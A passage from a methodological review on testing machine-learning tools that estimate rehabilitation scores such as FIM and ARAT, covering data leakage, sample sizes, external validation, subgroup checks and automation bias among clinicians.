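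That interval is somewhat too narrow, because the five networks share much of their training data. Varoquaux raises this objection to pooling errors across folds in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). He also advises against testing on one patient at a time, which is common in small medical studies, and recommends many random splits, each with 10% to 20% of the data held out for testing.

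Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, measured how much a careless procedure can inflate accuracy. They generated random numbers, assigned half the cases to each of two classes, and trained software to tell the classes apart. Since the numbers contained no information about the classes, an unbiased test should give an accuracy of 50%. Nested cross-validation and a separate test set both did so at nearly every sample size. When the researchers selected features and tuned the settings on all the data before cross-validating, accuracy was well above 50%, especially in small samples, and some bias remained with 1,000 cases.

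Choosing features on all the data biased the results far more than tuning the settings on all the data. This matters for rehabilitation studies that calculate dozens of movement features from a few patients. In an extreme case, Tannús and colleagues searched through 6,884 possible equations with data from 14 affected arms.

### The same patient in training and testing

Tests can also overstate a model's accuracy when the same person's recordings are in both the training set and the test set. The model may then identify the person and repeat the score it learned for them, without having learned how the score relates to movement.

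*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of software meant to detect Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with the disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person is recorded ten times. If the recordings are divided at random between training and testing, the software learns that anyone who walks at exactly 0.4 is healthy and anyone who walks at 0.6 is ill, and it classifies every test recording correctly. If it is tested on people whose recordings were not used in training, it does no better than chance, because speed does not separate the two groups.

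A FIM estimator could also rely on recognising the patient. The joint positions in a stick figure reveal a patient's height and limb lengths, which are the same in every recording, and FIM scores often change little from one session to the next. Software that recognises the patient therefore has a good chance of giving the right score.

Some patients in Masaki and colleagues' study had more than one recording session, and a ten-second video could supply two of the five-second clips that the network used. The paper describes a data split that kept the proportions of the two classes equal, but it does not mention keeping each patient's recordings together. If some patients had clips on both sides of the split, the published figures are too high for this reason as well.

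Saeb and colleagues measured the inflation on real data, using smartphone recordings of 30 people sitting, standing, lying down, walking, or going up or down stairs. When they split the recordings at random, the software misclassified about 2% of them, even with data from only two people. When they split by person, the error was 27% with two people and fell to 7–9% with 30. *One Small Step for a Man* estimated people's sex, age and height from a motion sensor's recording of a single step. Its results were also better with ordinary cross-validation than with splitting by person in every comparison.

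The remedy is to keep all of a patient's recordings in either the training set or the test set. Little argues, however, that splitting by person can make software look worse than it is, because people differ so much that leaving one out of training removes part of the pattern the software needs to learn. He also points out that it does not prevent other shortcuts. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, software can tell the groups apart by detecting age, however the researchers split the data.

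His second point is right, and applies to any FIM study in which the independent patients are also the youngest. His first is less persuasive for software that a ward will use on new admissions. As Varoquaux replies, a method meant for new patients has to be tested on new patients, and if it does badly because people differ, it will do badly on the ward too. If the software will instead follow patients whose earlier scores it has already learned, researchers should train on each patient's earlier recordings, test on the later ones, and compare the result with simply repeating the last score.

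Repeated recordings also make confidence intervals too narrow, because ten clips of one patient carry less information than one clip each of ten patients. If every patient contributes m clips and the errors on two clips of the same patient have a correlation of ρ, the clips are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

effective number = number of clips / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 500 clips from 50 patients and a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, the effective number of clips is 500 / 3.7, or 135. Researchers can calculate a 95% confidence interval without knowing ρ. They draw patients at random with replacement, keep all the clips of each patient they draw, recalculate the accuracy, and repeat this several thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results.

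Readers can't check any of this if a paper reports only the number of recordings. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) reviewed 264 studies, 46 of which gave the number of recordings, images or signals but no usable number of people.

### Why small studies report higher accuracy

Smaller published studies tend to report higher accuracy, even though software normally gets better with more training data. Vabalas and colleagues collected 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people. Half of the studies had 80 participants or fewer, and reported accuracy had a correlation of −0.70 with the logarithm of the sample size.

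Small samples alone cannot explain this, because an unbiased test on few patients is imprecise but about as likely to underestimate accuracy as to overestimate it. One likely cause of the bias towards high results is careless validation, which produced the same pattern in the experiments with random numbers, with the highest accuracy in the smallest samples. Selective publication is another likely cause, because a team may never write up a small pilot study that gives a poor result. Small studies may also have easier tasks, for instance if all the participants come from one clinic and resemble one another.

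Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 studies that estimated clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors and found that 28 had split their data by recording, which can put the same person's data in both the training and test sets. The median error in these studies was 5.6%, compared with 13% in those that split by person. The split may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups of studies had different tasks. Other researchers cited both groups about equally often, which suggests that few readers noticed the leakage.

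Small samples are still common in more recent work. Pinto Neto and Pinho reviewed 264 studies of Parkinson's disease from 2020 to 2026, which had a median accuracy of 95.3% and a median of 105 participants. They judged the sample too small for the model in 162 of them (61%), although this count depends partly on their own rule that a deep network trained on raw signals needs at least 500 participants.

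### An ARAT system tested on video segments

*Automated ARAT Scoring Using Multimodal Video Analysis* (Ahmed and Rikakis, 2025) describes a system in which several of these problems occur together. The system estimates scores on the ARAT, in which therapists grade 19 tasks from 0 (the patient cannot do any part of the task) to 3 (normal performance). The researchers filmed stroke patients from three angles as they grasped, carried and released objects. Three kinds of neural network analysed the films, one of them using the positions of the patient's joints and of the object, and the system combined their outputs. Its accuracy was 89.0%.

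The data consisted of 500 video segments from 50 patients. The researchers randomly assigned 80% of the segments to a training set and 20% to a validation set, and do not mention keeping each patient's segments in the same set. If every patient contributed ten segments, a typical validation segment would have had about seven others from the same patient in the training set. The 89.0% therefore does not show how well the system would score a patient it had not been trained on.

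The study also had no separate test set. The system combines the camera angles and the networks by weighted averages, and the researchers based the weights on accuracy in the same validation set that produced the 89.0%. The best single network reached 87.1%, so combining the networks gained 1.9 points. A gain that small could easily come from fitting the weights to the segments in that set.

With 100 validation segments, every accuracy should be a whole percentage, but the paper lists results such as 85.2% and 83.9%. The researchers may have averaged over several runs or held out a different number of segments.

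The system was trained and tested only on segments that therapists had scored 2 or 3, with 250 of each. A score of 2 means that the patient completes the task, but slowly or with difficulty. The system therefore makes the hard and useful distinction between normal movement and mildly or moderately impaired movement. It cannot give a 0 or a 1, so it would overrate every patient who could not finish a task. Its accuracy on the full scale is unknown, and the even split between 2s and 3s may not match the proportions on a real ward.

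Five clinicians then reviewed the system's ratings of all 500 segments. They saw the system's score beside the video, so their agreement is weaker evidence than blinded ratings would be. The training set also supplied 400 of the segments. If the system had memorised those and rated 89 of the other 100 correctly, it would be correct on 97.8% of the collection, so agreement over all 500 gives little information about new segments. The paper reports a preliminary agreement of 91.0% but describes the clinician study as ongoing.

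The same recordings could support a much better test. The researchers could use five-fold cross-validation with ten patients in each fold, and choose the weights within the training folds. Each of the 50 patients would then be tested once by a system that had not been trained on their data. If accuracy stayed at 89% and errors on the same patient's segments had a correlation of 0.3, the interval would run from about 84% to 94%. The clinicians could also score the segments before seeing the system's answers. The researchers would need the data they left out only to add the missing scores of 0 and 1.

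### How many patients a test needs

Researchers often follow a rule of thumb that testing a model requires at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider this a reasonable starting point but too crude, because the number needed also depends on the model and the patients. They recommend choosing how narrow the confidence interval should be for each performance measure, calculating how many patients each measure requires, and recruiting the largest number.

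Their example is a model that estimates the intensity of back pain on a scale from 0 to 100. A test on 53 people had found that its estimates explained 40% of the variation in pain (R² = 0.40), with an interval from 20% to 60%. To get an interval only 0.1 wide, the calculation is:

number of patients = 4 × R² × (1 − R²)² × (3.92 / width)² = 4 × 0.40 × 0.60² × (3.92 / 0.1)² = 886

Measuring the average error to within 2.5 points would require only 184 people, and the other two measures would require 235 and 258. The study therefore needs 886 people, about 17 times as many as the original test included.

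These calculations require a guess about how well the model will perform. If the true R² were 0.30, the pain study would need 905 people. In *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) propose that researchers state how uncertain their guess is and choose a sample that will probably be large enough across the plausible values.

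The number of patients needed also depends on which measures the researchers include. In *External Validation of a Machine Learning Model*, van der Gun, Selles and colleagues (2026) used 80 Danish stroke patients to test a model that predicts ARAT scores six months after a stroke. They calculated that they needed 48 patients, based on two measures of how closely predicted scores followed the real ones. If they had also wanted an interval for R² only 0.1 wide, they would have needed about 215, according to the formula above and their expected R² of 0.79. Although 80 was more than enough by their own criteria, few patients had predicted scores in the middle of the scale, so the results there were very uncertain.

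A FIM item's seven levels make this last problem worse. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* covers models that sort patients into two classes, which would suit a test of how well a model separates scores of 5 or lower from scores of 6 or higher. For outcomes with more than two categories, *How to develop, externally validate, and update multinomial prediction models* (2023) notes that no dedicated method for calculating sample size existed. The researchers calculated how many patients were needed to distinguish between pairs of categories and used the largest number.

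In such a calculation, the rarest level sets the requirement. Suppose software is right for 70% of the patients at a certain level, and a hospital wants to know this to within 10 percentage points. It needs 0.7 × 0.3 × (1.96 / 0.1)², or 81, test patients at that level, and the total depends on how common the level is:

| Share of patients at the level | Total test patients for ±10 points | Total test patients for ±15 points |
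|---|---|---|
| 26% (level 7 on stairs in Masaki's data) | 311 | 138 |
| 10% | 810 | 360 |
| 5% | 1,620 | 720 |
| 2% | 4,050 | 1,800 |

The first row alone calls for more test patients than the 277 whom Masaki and colleagues recorded for training and testing together.

Hospitals can reduce these totals by deliberately recruiting patients at the rare levels. With 81 patients at each of the seven levels, a test would need 567 people, even if one level accounts for only 2% of admissions. The accuracy at each level and the balanced accuracy would still be correct. But the overall accuracy, and the share of patients given a 7 who actually need a helper, would apply to an artificial mix of patients, so researchers would have to recalculate both using the proportions on a real ward.

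## Testing at other hospitals and on other patients

A test on thousands of patients gives little evidence about a new hospital if all of them came from the wards that supplied the training data. External validation means testing a finished model on patients from a setting that played no part in building it. Hospitals differ in many ways that can affect an estimator:

| What differs | Possible effect |
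|---|---|
| Diagnoses | Software trained mainly on hip fractures meets stroke patients with one weak arm |
| Severity | The training data contained few patients like those on the new ward |
| Cameras, sensors and rooms | The same movement produces different measurements if the camera is lower or the sensor sits elsewhere on the limb |
| Note-writing habits | Therapists who record only exercises leave out dressing and toileting, so the software gives fewer scores or guesses more |
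| Rater training | Local raters who are half a point stricter make the software look half a point too generous |
| Language | A language model may read Japanese notes less well than English ones, and abbreviations vary even within a country |

If the software disagrees with the raters at a new hospital, the cause could be either the software or the raters. Researchers can find out which by asking raters from the original hospital to score some of the new patients as well.

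A change in patients' severity can make estimates wrong on average even if the cameras, raters and software stay the same. In the earlier example, the software's estimates are on average 0.7 times as far from 5, the average score at its training hospital, as the true scores are. The software is well calibrated at that hospital, meaning that patients who get a given estimate have true scores that average that estimate. But if the average true score at another hospital is 3, the average estimate there will be 5 + 0.7 × (3 − 5), or 3.6. The software will overrate the new patients by an average of 0.6 points per item, or about 11 points over the 18 FIM items.

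### Why a random split does not test a new hospital

Masaki and colleagues recorded patients at five hospitals, pooled the data and held out a fifth of it for testing, rather than holding out all the data from one hospital. Their results are therefore evidence of how well the estimates work for other patients at those five hospitals, but accuracy may differ at other hospitals.

Pooling data from several hospitals can also make software look accurate when it has only recognised the hospital. Suppose 40 of 50 patients at one hospital are at level 7 for walking, compared with 10 of 50 at another. Software that detects only where a recording was made, and gives everyone at the first hospital a 7 and everyone at the second a lower score, has a balanced accuracy of 80% across the two hospitals. Within either hospital, its balanced accuracy is 50%, because it gives every patient the same score.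 A stick figure leaves out the room, but the height and angle of the camera may still affect the joint positions.

Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization*, found an extreme case of this in data on Parkinson's disease. The data came from 133 people who walked over a pressure-sensitive walkway at one of three American sites. One site had recorded 49 people with the disease and nobody without it, another had recorded 49 people without it and nobody with it, and only the third, in Seattle, had recorded both (16 with and 19 without). The researchers kept each person's data on one side of the split, as they should. In the table, an area under the curve of 0.5 would be no better than chance:

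| Information used | Test | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Site only | All three sites pooled | 0.955 |
| 159 measurements of walking | All three sites pooled | 0.882 |
| Site, age, sex and walking | All three sites pooled | 0.950 |
| Walking | Trained and tested within Seattle | 0.668 |
| Walking | Trained at the other two sites, tested in Seattle | 0.576 |

A rule that uses only the site ranks everyone from the all-Parkinson's site highest, everyone from Seattle next and everyone from the remaining site lowest. There are 65 × 68, or 4,420, ways to pair a person who has the disease with one who does not. The rule orders 4,116 of these pairs correctly and ties on the 304 pairs within Seattle. The area under the curve is the share of pairs in the right order, counting each tie as half, so the rule scores 4,268 / 4,420, or 0.97, close to the 0.955 from cross-validation.

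The two Seattle results are imprecise because only 35 people took part there. Their 95% intervals run from 0.48 to 0.84 and from 0.38 to 0.77, so it remains unclear whether walking measurements can detect the disease. The pooled 0.882 doesn't resolve this, because the site could also be identified from the measurements among people with the same diagnosis. The sites were distinguishable even though they used the same equipment models, software and protocol. Hospitals with different cameras would probably be even easier to tell apart.

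Sifat and colleagues recommend that researchers count how many patients of each class come from each site, test a model that predicts from the site alone, and report results within each site. For a FIM estimator, the equivalent site-only baseline gives every patient the most common score at their hospital.

### Leaving out one hospital at a time

With data from five hospitals, researchers can train the software on data from four, test it on data from the fifth, and repeat this until each hospital has been the test site once. Because the training data exclude the test hospital, the software can't predict more accurately by recognising that hospital. As with ordinary cross-validation, the researchers must choose the exercise, features and settings again in each round.

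The spread of the five results matters as much as their average. Suppose the balanced accuracies are 78%, 74%, 71%, 66% and 61%. The average is 70% and the standard deviation is 6.7 points. If a sixth hospital resembles these five and results follow a bell curve, the 95% range for its result is:

70 ± 2.78 × 6.7 × √(1 + 1/5) = 70 ± 20

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five results give only a rough estimate of the spread. The result at the sixth hospital could therefore be anywhere from about 50%, which is useless, to about 90%. Some of the spread comes from the small number of patients at each site, so larger tests would narrow the range, but learning much more about differences between hospitals requires including more hospitals.

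Even this method may not identify the version that works best elsewhere. Caiola and Weitz (2026), in *More Motion Is Not Always Better Motion*, built software that grades how badly parkinsonism affects a person's walking, from 0 (normal) to 3. They compared versions by leaving out one of four groups of patients at a time, using 2,950 graded walks in total. The organisers of a competition then scored the same versions on a hidden test set that included sites absent from the training data. The figures below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each grade:

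| Extra movement data used in training | Leaving out one group | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.374 | 0.51 |
| Computer-generated movement | 0.363 | 0.43 |
| Recorded walks | 0.393 | 0.53 |
| Recorded walks, longer training | 0.406 | 0.47 |

The two columns cover different numbers of grades, so only the versions' rankings can be compared. The version with longer training ranked first when the researchers left out one group at a time, but third on the hidden test. Caiola and Weitz attribute such disagreements to differences in how the hidden sites recorded and processed the walks. There were also only four groups, and they may all have differed from the new sites in the same way.

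Their first column leaves out grade 3 because only two of the four groups contained it. A FIM study could have the same problem at its rarest levels. If nearly all the patients at level 1 are at one hospital, the model will have almost none to train on when that hospital is held out for testing, and the test set will contain almost none when any other hospital is held out.

The best system, which combined three networks, had a macro-F1 of 0.58 and a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.41 on the hidden test. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers tried more than 20 versions on that test and 0.58 is the highest result. Adding walks from a third site to the extra training data lowered the macro-F1 to 0.50, so training on more hospitals does not guarantee better results at a new one. Shifting the new sites' measurements to correct for differences in their averages also made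 the results worse.

### A Dutch model tested in Denmark

Van der Gun and colleagues tested a finished model in another country. It predicts a future ARAT score from an assessment made about two weeks after a stroke, but the same checks apply to software that estimates a current score.

The developers built the model with data from 44 Dutch centres, all on people with a first stroke caused by a blocked artery. The 80 new patients came from one Danish rehabilitation hospital. Their strokes were more severe on average, and 18 of them had had a bleed in the brain, a type of stroke absent from the training data. The Danish patients still recovered better, with a median ARAT score of 53 out of 57 at six months, compared with 38 in a Dutch test group of 58 patients.

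The median absolute error was 5.7 points in Denmark and 3.9 in the Dutch test group, meaning that half of the Danish predictions were within 5.7 points of the real score. A quarter of the Danish predictions were wrong by more than 15.1 points, and a quarter of the Dutch predictions by more than 13.0. The difference between the countries was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), but this does not show that the model works equally well in both, since tests on 80 and 58 people could easily miss a real difference.

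To measure calibration, the researchers fitted a straight line through the real scores plotted against the predictions. If predictions are right on average all along the scale, the line has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The Danish line was:

average real score = 18.3 + 0.66 × predicted score

| Predicted score | Average real score on the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.6 | +16.6 |
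| 20 | 31.5 | +11.5 |
| 40 | 44.7 | +4.7 |
| 55 | 54.6 | −0.4 |

The intercept of 18.3 is the average outcome on the line for patients with a predicted score of 0. The slope of 0.66 means that when two predictions differ by 10 points, the average outcomes differ by only 6.6. The predictions are too spread out, and most of the error is among the low predictions. The straight line is only a rough summary, and it exaggerates the error for predictions of 40 or more, where the real averages were close to the predicted ones.

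The median error hides this problem because it depends only on the patients in the middle. Most Danish patients recovered well, and the model predicted good outcomes accurately. If 60 of 80 patients had errors below 6 points, the median error would be the same, and below 6, whether the other 20 had errors of 30 points or 50.

The model also gave each patient a range that should contain the real score 80% of the time. The range contained the real score for 73% of patients, or about 58 of 80, rather than the expected 64. The shortfall of six patients could be due to chance. But a narrow range can be misleading. One patient had an ARAT score of 0 eleven days after the stroke, and the model predicted a poor outcome with little uncertainty. The patient recovered far better than the range allowed.

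The researchers decided against using the fitted line to correct the predictions because patients with low predictions tended to end up with either a score below 10 or one above 35. For example, if two patients both had a prediction of 5 but their real scores were 3 and 45, the line would raise both predictions to 21.6. The errors would change from 2 and 40 points to about 19 and 23, leaving the average error at 21 points. The corrected predictions would be better calibrated but no more accurate, and neither would be useful.

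The model also underpredicted in the Dutch data, so the problem is mainly a weakness of the model rather than a result of using it in Denmark. Van der Gun and colleagues think the model needs other information to separate the two kinds of patient, such as tests of the nerve pathways from the brain to the arm. They warn that until then, nobody should use a low prediction to justify giving a patient less therapy.

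### An Italian model and a return to Florence

Campagnini, Sodero and colleagues, in *Prediction of the functional outcome of intensive inpatient rehabilitation after stroke*, also tested a prediction model on new patients. The model uses information from admission to predict the modified Barthel Index at discharge, on a scale from 0 to 100. The results seem to be better for the new patients than for the original ones:

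| | Internal test | New patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 220 | 165 |
| Median absolute error | 11.5 | 9.2 (8.96 in the results section) |
| Correlation with the real score | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Median score at admission | 26 | 42 |
| Median score at discharge | 62.5 | 78 |
| Spread of the middle half of discharge scores | 52 | 37 |

All 165 new patients were treated in Florence, as were 125 of the 220 patients whose data trained the model. The paper calls this an external validation, but it tested the model on later patients at a hospital that had already supplied training data. The results are useful evidence that the model will continue to work in Florence, and little evidence of how well it would work at other hospitals.

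The error was probably smaller because the new patients' discharge scores were easier to predict, not because the model performed better. These patients were less disabled at admission, and their discharge scores were closer together. As a share of the spread in the table, the median error rose slightly, from 22% to 25%. The correlation probably fell because the new patients were more alike.

Exclusions may have made the new group even easier. Campagnini and colleagues left out 52 of the 217 people in the new study because they had no discharge score or were still in hospital, compared with 14 of 234 in the original study. Patients still in hospital probably include many of the slowest to recover. Some measurements also changed between the studies. For example, the researchers had to treat percentages on a muscle strength test as equivalent to percentages on the Fugl-Meyer, which mainly assesses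 control of movement.

Campagnini and colleagues also describe a more independent test. Scrutinio and colleagues had used data from 2,180 stroke patients to build two models, one predicting who would leave rehabilitation with a motor FIM score above 61 and the other who would reach a set grade of physical independence. When García-Rudolph and colleagues tested both on 710 patients elsewhere, the models still ranked patients well, with areas under the curve of at least 0.85. But the area under the curve depends only on the ranking, so it would be just as high if the models had given every patient far too low a chance of success.

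### How rare external tests are

Cao and colleagues found no external validation in 22 studies of software for spasticity, which included 1,114 people. Of the 18 studies that graded severity, 13 left out patients with the worst grade, and only four covered the whole scale. Software trained without the worst grade will probably underrate those patients' spasticity, and a test that also leaves them out will not detect the problem. The studies reported accuracies of 74% to 96%, but accuracy could be considerably lower on a ward that includes such patients.

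Pinto Neto and Pinho found external tests in 20 of 264 studies of Parkinson's disease. Nearly all of these studies concerned diagnosis rather than scoring, and the reviewers chose mostly well-cited papers, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. Ten of the 20 allowed a direct comparison with an internal test. Performance was lower in the external test in eight of them and higher in two. For six studies that reported accuracy, the change ranged from a fall of 29 percentage points to a rise of 1.8. In another study, the area under the curve for a model that analysed voices fell from 0.98 to 0.78.

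These figures are too few and varied to predict how much accuracy a FIM estimator would lose at a new hospital. Song, Si and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Prediction and Management of Stroke Rehabilitation* that most rehabilitation models still rest on internal validation or early exploratory studies.

The FIM study by Nishiyama and colleagues is unusual because its language model had no training on the hospital's scores. The test in Moriyama therefore partly resembled an external one, but it covered only one hospital, where therapists share a language and probably many writing habits. Running the same model and instructions on notes from several other hospitals would be a fairly easy next step.

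### Checking groups of patients

A hospital-wide average can hide poor results for some patients. For a FIM estimator, the most important groups to check are the most dependent patients, people with different diagnoses (such as a stroke or a broken hip) and those who use walking aids. Researchers should also compare results by age and sex, in case the software uses either as a shortcut.

Comparing two groups takes far more patients than measuring accuracy in one. Suppose software scores an item exactly right for 70% of patients who walk without an aid and 60% of those who use one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study with equal groups needs:

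patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² = 353

If only 15% of the ward's patients use an aid and the researchers test everyone who arrives, the same calculation shows that they need about 1,450 patients, including about 217 with an aid. Comparing average errors requires fewer patients. If errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, two groups of 174 are enough to detect a difference of 0.3 points. The Danish study had 18 patients with a bleed in the brain. Even if the scores of exactly 80% of such patients fell within the model's ranges, a test on 18 could easily give any figure from about 62% to 98%.

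Finding no significant difference in a small group does not show that the estimates are accurate for that group. Researchers should report each group's confidence interval to show how large the error could still be. They should also choose the groups in advance, because five independent comparisons at the 5% significance level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

Errors may also differ between diagnoses because the groups differ in severity. If stroke patients are more dependent than patients with fractures, software whose estimates are too close to the average will overrate them more, even if its errors are the same for equally dependent patients in both groups. Comparing patients with the same reference score separates an effect of diagnosis from an effect of severity. The remedy depends on which effect is responsible, but the ward's stroke patients get scores that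 are too high in either case.

### What PROBAST+AI and TRIPOD+AI ask

*TRIPOD+AI statement*, by Collins, Moons and colleagues, sets out the minimum that researchers should report when they develop or test a clinical prediction model. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a way to score how completely a paper reports these items. Complete reporting doesn't make a study good, but readers can't judge a study properly when details are missing. In the Parkinson's review, for example, 61% of papers did not state how the disease was diagnosed.

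*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides a tool for judging the methods used to develop and test a model. It covers models that classify a patient's present state and models that predict a future one. Sixteen questions concern how well the developers built the model, and 18 concern whether the test results are likely to be biased. Both sets cover the patients and data, the information the model uses, the outcome, and the analysis.

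Some of the tool's questions apply directly to the FIM studies. One is whether the people who assessed the outcome did so without knowing the model's input. In Moriyama, they probably did know it, because therapists wrote the notes and also took part in the FIM ratings. Another is whether the researchers prevented data leakage, which is unclear from Masaki and colleagues' description of their split. A third is whether the outcome suits the intended use. Masaki and colleagues' software separates level 7 from all lower levels, so it does not suit ward staff who want to know which patients need a helper.

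A high risk of bias means that the published accuracy may differ systematically from the true accuracy, not that the model performs badly. Moons and colleagues stress that bias can act in either direction. For example, if a hurried ward records FIM scores carelessly, good software will disagree with many of those scores and look worse than it is. A low risk of bias means only that the result is believable, even if it shows that the software is useless.

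The ratings also depend on how reviewers apply the tool. Pinto Neto and Pinho rated 98.1% of the studies they reviewed as high risk. They used an adapted version of the original PROBAST in which one unfavourable answer was enough for a high-risk rating, and a missing external test counted as an unfavourable answer. Without that question, the share was 81.4%. PROBAST+AI leaves more room for judgement, and reviewers can still give a low-risk rating to a model with a large dataset and a sound internal test. Cao and colleagues rated all 22 spasticity studies as high risk because of problems in the analysis, such as small samples and possible leakage. They rated the choice of patients, the measurements and the outcomes as low risk, so better analysis and a test at another hospital might show that some of this software works well.

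## Risks when estimates guide patient care

Suppose 30 of the 100 patients on a ward can move safely between bed and chair without a helper. A tool sorts all 100 by whether they need a helper. It is right for 75% of each group, which is close to the best results Masaki and colleagues got from video.

| | Tool: independent | Tool: needs a helper | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 22.5 | 7.5 | 30 |
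| Needs a helper | 17.5 | 52.5 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The tool classifies 40 patients as independent, but 17 or 18 of them (44%) need a helper. Of the 60 it classifies as needing a helper, 7 or 8 do not need one.

### What each error does to patients

If nurses acted on these results, 17 or 18 people would get out of bed alone when someone should be beside them. If each made six transfers a day, there would be about 105 unsafe transfers daily. If one in 1,000 ended in a fall (an invented rate), the ward would have an extra fall about every ten days, and some of those falls would cause hip fractures.

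The opposite error, underestimating what patients can do, is less visible. Seven or eight people who could move alone would have to ring for a nurse and wait. At five minutes per transfer, the unnecessary help would take nearly four hours of staff time a day. The patients would also lose practice at the activity they came to relearn, and some would stay longer because staff thought they could not yet manage at home.

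Patients can lose therapy if their estimated scores are too high, because they may seem to have finished recovering, or if the scores stay too low, because they may seem not to benefit from treatment. Software that overestimates the scores of the most dependent patients adds to the first risk for those who most need help.

### How much error a decision can tolerate

Suppose staff judge that leaving a patient wrongly unsupervised is R times as bad as supervising one needlessly. Letting patients transfer alone does less harm than supervising them only if the share who need a helper is below:

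acceptable share = 1 / (1 + R)

The ratios below are only examples, and a ward would have to choose its own with its patients:

| Decision based on "independent" | Harm if the tool is wrong | Ratio R | Acceptable share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the patient transfer alone | A fall | 20 | 5% |
| End daily therapy | Lost recovery | 5 | 17% |
| Put the patient lower on the list for a new rating | A rating a few days late | 1 | 50% |

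The tool's 44% is acceptable only for the last decision. To meet the 5% limit and still identify 22.5 of the 30 independent patients, the tool could wrongly clear only about one of the 70 who need a helper, so it would have to be right for 98.4% of them.

The same tool might still be good enough for planning staff numbers. It estimates that 40% of patients are independent when the true share is 30%, but a manager who knows its error rates can correct this. If q is the true share, the tool reports 0.75q + 0.25(1 − q). Setting this equal to 0.40 gives q = 0.30. The correction recovers the ward's true share without identifying which patients the tool misclassified, and it fails if the error rates change.

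### Automation bias

Developers often respond to such calculations by pointing out that a therapist makes the final decision. This protects patients only if the therapist notices the errors. People tend to accept a computer's answer even when other evidence contradicts it, which is known as automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning,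 compared with 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7).

If the planted errors did no harm in the other three cases, the loss in the affected cases was about twice as large, or 28 points. But the comparison group had correct advice, which probably raised its scores, so the loss might have been smaller if the trial had used a comparison group with no advice.

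A mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is closer to FIM scoring because the readers had to choose a category on a graded scale. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
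|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If therapists caught errors as often as the very experienced radiologists did, about ten of the 17 or 18 patients wrongly classified as independent would still be at risk. This figure is only a rough guide, because a therapist who has worked with a patient all week knows far more about him than a radiologist can learn from one image. However, a night nurse who has never met him may rely on the estimate on the screen.

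Smaller effects are possible too. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people interpreting X-rays, correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8. At those rates, a tool that is right 75% of the time would improve accuracy by about nine points overall:

0.75 × 13.4 − 0.25 × 4.8 = 8.9

For students, the loss from wrong feedback was twice as large, at 9.6 points. These results are a fair argument for using imperfect software, since people also make mistakes without it. However, they do not show whether a ward should use it to decide which patients can move about alone, because a needless escort and a missed fall risk have equal weight in the average.

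### What a therapist needs to see

The evidence for explanations, a popular remedy, is mixed. In *Opportunities of a Machine Learning-based Decision Support System for Stroke Rehabilitation Assessment* (2020), seven therapists from four centres used software that rated stroke patients' exercises and analysed each patient's movement. Showing the analysis with the ratings increased the therapists' trust, but more trust helps only when the rating is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. It also notes that people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

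Making estimates easy to check therefore seems more promising than making them persuasive. Software that scores patients from notes should show the sentence behind each score, its date and who wrote it. If the software gives a woman a 6 for toilet transfers because a therapist wrote "walks to the bathroom with frame", a nurse can see that the therapist did not record whether anyone went with her. For video, the therapist needs the clip itself, because a stick figure or a map of highlighted joints does not show a nurse standing just behind the patient.

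The therapist also needs to know how uncertain the score is. Suppose the software gives a 45% chance that a patient is at level 6, 40% that he is at level 5 and 15% that he is at level 4. The most likely score is 6, which means no helper, yet there is a 55% chance that he needs one. A screen that shows only the 6 would mislead even a careful reader. The percentages also have to be calibrated, so that about 55 of every 100 patients with this result need a helper.

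When the evidence for a score is missing, the software should show what is missing instead of a score. The model used by Nishiyama and colleagues could leave an item unscored, but it could not produce any estimates on a day without a therapy note. Patients who are too ill for therapy have no such note, so their last estimate may come from a better day. If a man could stand alone on Monday and develops a fever on Wednesday, a screen that still shows Monday's score of 6 is dangerous. Old estimates should carry a prominent date and disappear after a set time.

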